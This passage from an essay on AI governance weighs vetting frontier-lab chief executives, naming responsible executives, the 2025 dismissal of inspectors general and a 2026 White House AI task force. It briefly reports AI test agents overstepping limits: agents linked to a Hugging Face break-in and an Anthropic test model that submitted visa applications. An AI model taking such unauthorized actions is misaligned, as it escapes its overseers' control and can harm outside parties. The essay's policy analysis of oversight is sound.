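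Under a full regime, a frontier developer's chief executive would need a regulator's approval. References from former colleagues could have revealed the allegations in the OpenAI memos before an appointment. A regulator could also reject a candidate with a record of hiding safety problems whom a board might appoint because it was too impressed by their talent.

I doubt that governments should start there, though. Banks have thousands of managers with long records in similar jobs, but only a handful of people have ever run a frontier developer. Reasonable people still disagree about Altman after a trial and a long investigation, and an official with two months to decide probably wouldn't settle the matter. The power would also be tempting to abuse. A president could threaten to find a chief executive unfit because the company refused to let the army use its models.

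A test for managers would also miss some of the people with the most power over a company, because they hold it through their shares. If a regulator barred Mark Zuckerberg from running Meta, he could still use his votes to choose the directors who would appoint his replacement. British regulators deal with this problem by vetting anyone who wants to acquire 10% or more of a bank.

Assigned responsibility would be easier to copy and harder to abuse. If OpenAI had filed a statement naming the executive responsible for isolating its test agents, investigators would have known whom to ask about the warnings that preceded the Hugging Face break-in. The executive would also have had a strong personal reason to read them. Companies might name someone too junior to stop a test, so the law should require the named person to have the power to stop one.

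### Dismissing the watchdogs

After Watergate, the United States created some of its best-known watchdogs over government officials. A 1978 law put inspectors general inside federal agencies to investigate waste, fraud and abuse. It requires presidents to choose them for integrity and ability, regardless of party. The president can remove them, but Congress strengthened the law in 2022 so that the president must give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons.

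On 24 January 2025, four days after returning to office, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email. He did not give Congress notice or reasons specific to each case. Eight of them sued. In September 2025 a federal judge, Ana Reyes, ruled that the dismissals had obviously broken the law, but refused to reinstate the eight because Trump could send Congress the notice and dismiss them again 30 days later.

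At best, the law had therefore made dismissal slower and more embarrassing, and only if the president obeyed it. In Hurwicz's terms, the illegal move was no less attractive than the legal one, because both ended with the inspectors out of office. The circle of guards also fails here because one guard can dismiss the guard who is watching him. Inspectors who kept their jobs could presumably conclude that an unwelcome report might get them dismissed too.

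A serious argument for presidential control is that voters can remove a president but not an inspector general, and an official whom nobody can dismiss may become lazy, partisan or captured. Popper's test for a government, that people can get rid of it without bloodshed, applies to regulators too. But the power to dismiss an official need not belong to the person that official is investigating. Congress could require a panel of judges to find good cause before a dismissal, although the Constitution may not allow such limits on the president's power over executive officials. With less legal risk, Congress could require the agencies to publish their findings on fixed dates, so that a new appointee could not quietly stop publishing them.

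### A task force built around Jay Clayton

Inspectors general have a basis in law, whereas Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force in a social media post on 4 October 2026. He put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026).

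The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has until about 12 February 2027 to finish its work. It commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate fixes. Their first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. But no new laws or rules came up at the meeting, according to a White House account cited in Stan (2026), *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

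There are good reasons for giving the job to a few powerful people. Clayton used to chair the SEC, so he knows how to make companies disclose things they would rather hide. Ferguson's commission can already issue subpoenas. Kupor argues that static legislation could quickly become obsolete, and a small group can change course faster than Congress. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that Kupor and other officials also think the audits and board reports in the White House accord will carry serious consequences under securities law. A company could be in trouble if it told investors its controls were sound after its auditor had told the board otherwise. But securities law protects investors, and a model could harm many other people without making a company's statements to its shareholders false.

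The same charter could produce quite different policies depending on who wins the argument inside the group. Curi describes Bessent and Wiles as encouraging some oversight, including the Commerce Department's voluntary model reviews, while Michael is wary of rules that might slow development or reduce competition. Michael is also designing the system companies will use to warn the government about breaches and hacks. He may do it well, but someone in that position can weaken a reporting system by, for example, defining a breach narrowly.

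Kupor said that there was "no daylight" between the president and anyone else on the need to win the AI race. If he is right, who sits on the group matters less than it seems, because the members will do what Trump wants. Trump could also dissolve the group or replace Clayton without giving Congress notice or reasons. The companies' 3 December deadlines are part of what Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls a "nonbinding accord", so a later chair could let the companies miss them.

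In June 2026 a House committee advanced Representative Jay Obernolte's bill to establish CAISI in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That would make it harder for a president to abolish the centre, though legal protection did not prevent the dismissal of inspectors general. Requiring the centre to publish test results by a fixed date would add another safeguard, because outsiders would notice a missing report even if the centre had no director to complain about it.
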